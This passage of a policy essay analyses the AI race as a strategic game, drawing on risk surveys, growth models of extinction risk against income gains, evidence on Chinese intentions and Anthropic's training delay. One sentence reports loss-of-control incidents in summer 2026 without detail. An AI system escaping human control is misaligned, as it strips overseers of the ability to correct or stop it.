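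Klainerman lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent, without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Of all these figures, only Williams's is conditional in the way the matrix requires. To use it, we would still need to know how much risk he thinks would remain after a slowdown.

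These researchers chose to speak out, so they may not be typical. But opinion in the field seems to have shifted. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought slower AI progress would be best for humanity, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. A newer survey, reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), found that more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

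*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much estimates can depend on the audience and the wording. People attending an event at Harvard answered a version of Grace and colleagues' first question with the word "unimpeded" added. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with the researchers' 16.2 percent. Much of the gap is probably because they had chosen to attend a discussion of the danger. But "unimpeded" development is also closer to a race, so some of the gap may reflect a belief that racing is more dangerous.

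The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which questioned experts in several rounds, comes closer to comparing racing with restraint. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but only five with practical safety measures. However, the study counts a financial loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe. A government that expected to win lasting dominance would accept a loss of that size, so these probabilities can't be used as estimates of q.

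*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10 percent across 241 AI models given the survey question, with nine in ten estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence for the figure because the models were trained on much of the same human writing.

### What people in national security believe

A government's choice depends on what its own officials believe. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. Nearly half had worked in the US defense department and a third in the Executive Office of the President. They call their central question the "Compton Constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge whether the risk of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was acceptable.

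Unusually, the survey asked about both the risk and the respondent's own cutoff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61 percent of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. Only 40 percent thought that a catastrophe by 2050 was at least 5 percent likely. If respondents had the same risk in mind both times, at least 21 percent of them must have a cutoff below 5 percent.

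That is lower than the running example's cutoff, even though the survey defined catastrophe as the death of at least 10 million people, far short of extinction. The low cutoffs suggest that many practitioners consider the gains from leadership modest. But their estimates may include the misuse of AI to make biological or cyber weapons, which 72 percent ranked among the top three threats and which American restraint wouldn't fully prevent.

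The question also doesn't specify what China is doing. A respondent above the cutoff might hold back if China did but still race if China raced, as in an assurance game. The survey also provides no evidence about Chinese officials' beliefs, which matter just as much. Respondents answered before several loss-of-control incidents in the summer of 2026, which the lead author thinks would have influenced their answers.

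Many of the respondents no longer hold office, and the people in charge have been less specific. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which indicates that he places a high value on winning but gives no probability of catastrophe. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but also gave no probability. Their signatures show that they considered the risk real, but a person could sign whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

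### How bad catastrophe is compared with the gains

In the running example, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 2024 offers a check on this ratio. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026) restates the model and then adds a race to it.

In the central example, each year of using AI raises income by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. People in the United States now value an extra year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, they have less use for additional income and more to lose by dying, so this multiple rises. Society should stop using AI once the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

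How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income is worth as much as the last, society should continue for 40 years. By then income has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 percent. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is 4.4 percent.

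Jones's society can stop at any time, but a race to superintelligence is more like a single gamble. The same assumptions give a first cutoff for that gamble. D is 6, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and W is the value of the extra income in the same units. Both the gain and the loss apply to every remaining year of life, so the number of years cancels out. If each doubling of income is worth half as much as the last, the first adds 0.5 and all doublings together add only 1. The cutoff therefore can't exceed 1/7, or 14 percent, however rich the winner becomes.

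| Value of each doubling of income | Accumulated risk accepted in Jones's model | First cutoff, income rises 10-fold | First cutoff, income rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same as the last | 33% | 28% | 100% |
| half the last | 4.4% | 13% | 14% |
| a quarter of the last | 2.4% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

If income is unlimited, catastrophe is six times as bad as winning is good in the second row and 12 times as bad in the third. The running example's ratio of nine is between these two, so it is plausible for a player who cares about income and survival.

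Longer lives would raise the cutoff, as in Bostrom's calculation, and counting future generations would lower it. Doubling people's remaining years at today's income puts the cutoff at 50 percent. If counting future generations makes extinction ten times as bad, the 14 percent cutoff in the second row falls to 1.6 percent. Neither calculation includes power over a rival, which has no market price and may be what a government wants most.

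Jones returned to the subject in 2025 and asked how much to spend on reducing the risk. Currie gives the main result as about 2 percent of national income if the risk of extinction is around 1 percent. A player who can spend to reduce the risk has a third option besides racing and holding back.

### What a race adds to Jones's model

In Currie's version, a leader and a follower each decide how much AI to use, and the side that ends up with the more capable AI wins. Using more AI makes a side richer and more capable but increases the risk of extinction for both. The loser gets a fixed share of the winner's income. Currie uses shares of 70 to 80 percent, partly because Japan's income per person had reached 77 percent of the American level by 1980, 35 years after its defeat.

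Suppose the loser gets 70 percent and the leader has about half the lead it would need to ignore the follower. The leader must then use so much AI that the follower no longer wants to overtake it. If every doubling of income is worth the same, the risk of extinction rises from 33 percent without a race to 75 percent with one. If each doubling is worth half the last, Currie's formula gives a rise from 4.4 to 12 percent. The race makes matters worse in both cases, but the value of extra income makes an even larger difference. (The formula omits the additional income that the follower would earn by using enough AI to overtake. Including it would make the race more dangerous still.)

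The follower eventually gives up because both sides have become rich. A 30 percent cut in income matters less to a rich country, while the added risk of extinction is the same as before. Faster growth therefore makes the race less intense. Currie doubts that this would matter much in practice, since it's hard to imagine China dropping out because the United States promised enough growth for everyone. The effect also depends on the winner sharing, because a side that expects to be subjugated has no reason to relax as its rival gets richer.

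Currie also finds that more dangerous AI can sometimes lead to a better outcome, because both sides use less of it. This happens only if they know about the danger. If one side badly underestimates it, more dangerous AI makes the outcome worse.

### Whether China is racing

In the matrices, both players might want to build superintelligence first. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that China does not yet appear to want this. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to win. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors associated with the United States created almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some of these actors are technology companies with a commercial interest in the story.

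According to a reader's comment under *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Chinese policy aims instead to spread cheap models widely and to build AI into machines for industry and social work. The comment cites China's 15th Five-Year Plan and documents from technical committees at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The claim is worth checking, but one reader's summary can't establish what the government intends.

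Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that critics of a moratorium cite this as proof that China would not stop. The plan is good evidence that at least one large Chinese company aims to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence of the Chinese state's goals. The data centers could also serve ordinary customers.

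American policy isn't consistent either. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Yet the government has loosened its chip export controls several times and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Currie's model implies that a leader should not allow such sales, because they help the follower catch up.

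An American official deciding whether to race needs to estimate how likely China is to hold back if the United States does. In the running example, at a 20 percent risk, holding back requires 44 percent confidence that the rival will do the same. A 60 percent chance that China isn't racing now doesn't show that this requirement is met. China may be inactive because its leaders do not expect superintelligence soon, and they could change course after an American breakthrough. They could also start racing because Americans keep telling them that a race is under way, which is Rendall and colleagues' main worry.

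A model with two players may also have too few. A 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. If any of the others could build AGI while the United States and China held back, some risk would remain even under mutual restraint, which raises the cutoff as in the official's case above. Each country is also more than a single player. American companies race one another, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that a government facing an election may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest.

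### What continued racing reveals

The KU Leuven essay infers from current investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. That could explain the race, but rivals in an assurance game also race if they distrust each other. Some of the investment may come from companies that want to sell AI and don't believe in superintelligence.

Offers to stop would tell us more, because the games differ in how a player responds to them.

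| Game | If the rival promises to stop and the player believes it | If offered a fully enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | races | refuses |
| Prisoner's dilemma | races | accepts |
| Assurance game | holds back | accepts |

Statements alone would not show which of the three games the players are in. In all three, a player that intends to race does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to praise restraint. Steps that require a sacrifice, such as letting inspectors into data centers before the other side does, are more informative. Even a refusal to sign an agreement can mislead, since a government might doubt the enforcement rather than prefer the race.

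### Anthropic's training delay

One company's recent decision shows how hard it is to infer from behavior which game is being played. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial, large-scale training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

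This may still be compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, even though no player in that game gains by holding back alone. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company determined to win could accept that in return for better protection against theft or a better reputation. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also take some precautions while they race.

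The delay would also make sense in an assurance game, as a signal that Anthropic would do more if its rivals joined in. Or Anthropic may be acting like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who slows down because its own lead creates the danger. Only harmony fits badly, because in that game Anthropic would stop building altogether.

The rivals' response will be better evidence. If OpenAI and Google also slow down, that will suggest they were racing partly out of fear. If they carry on, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, or they may not regard a six-week delay as restraint. Neither response would show which game the United States and China are playing, because governments have different values and can do things to each other that companies cannot.

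### A checklist for claims about the race

Anyone who says the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or any other single type of game should be able to answer these questions.

1. Who are the players, and does holding back mean that they stop building or only that they build more slowly?
2. How likely is catastrophe if a player races, and how likely is it if both hold back?
3. How bad is catastrophe compared with winning, and in whose judgment? A probability alone cannot identify the game.
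4. Does a second racer add to the danger, and by how much?
5. Do both players hold these beliefs? If one is below the first cutoff, it will race whatever the other thinks.
6. What does each player expect the other to do if it holds back?
7. What behavior would count against the claim?
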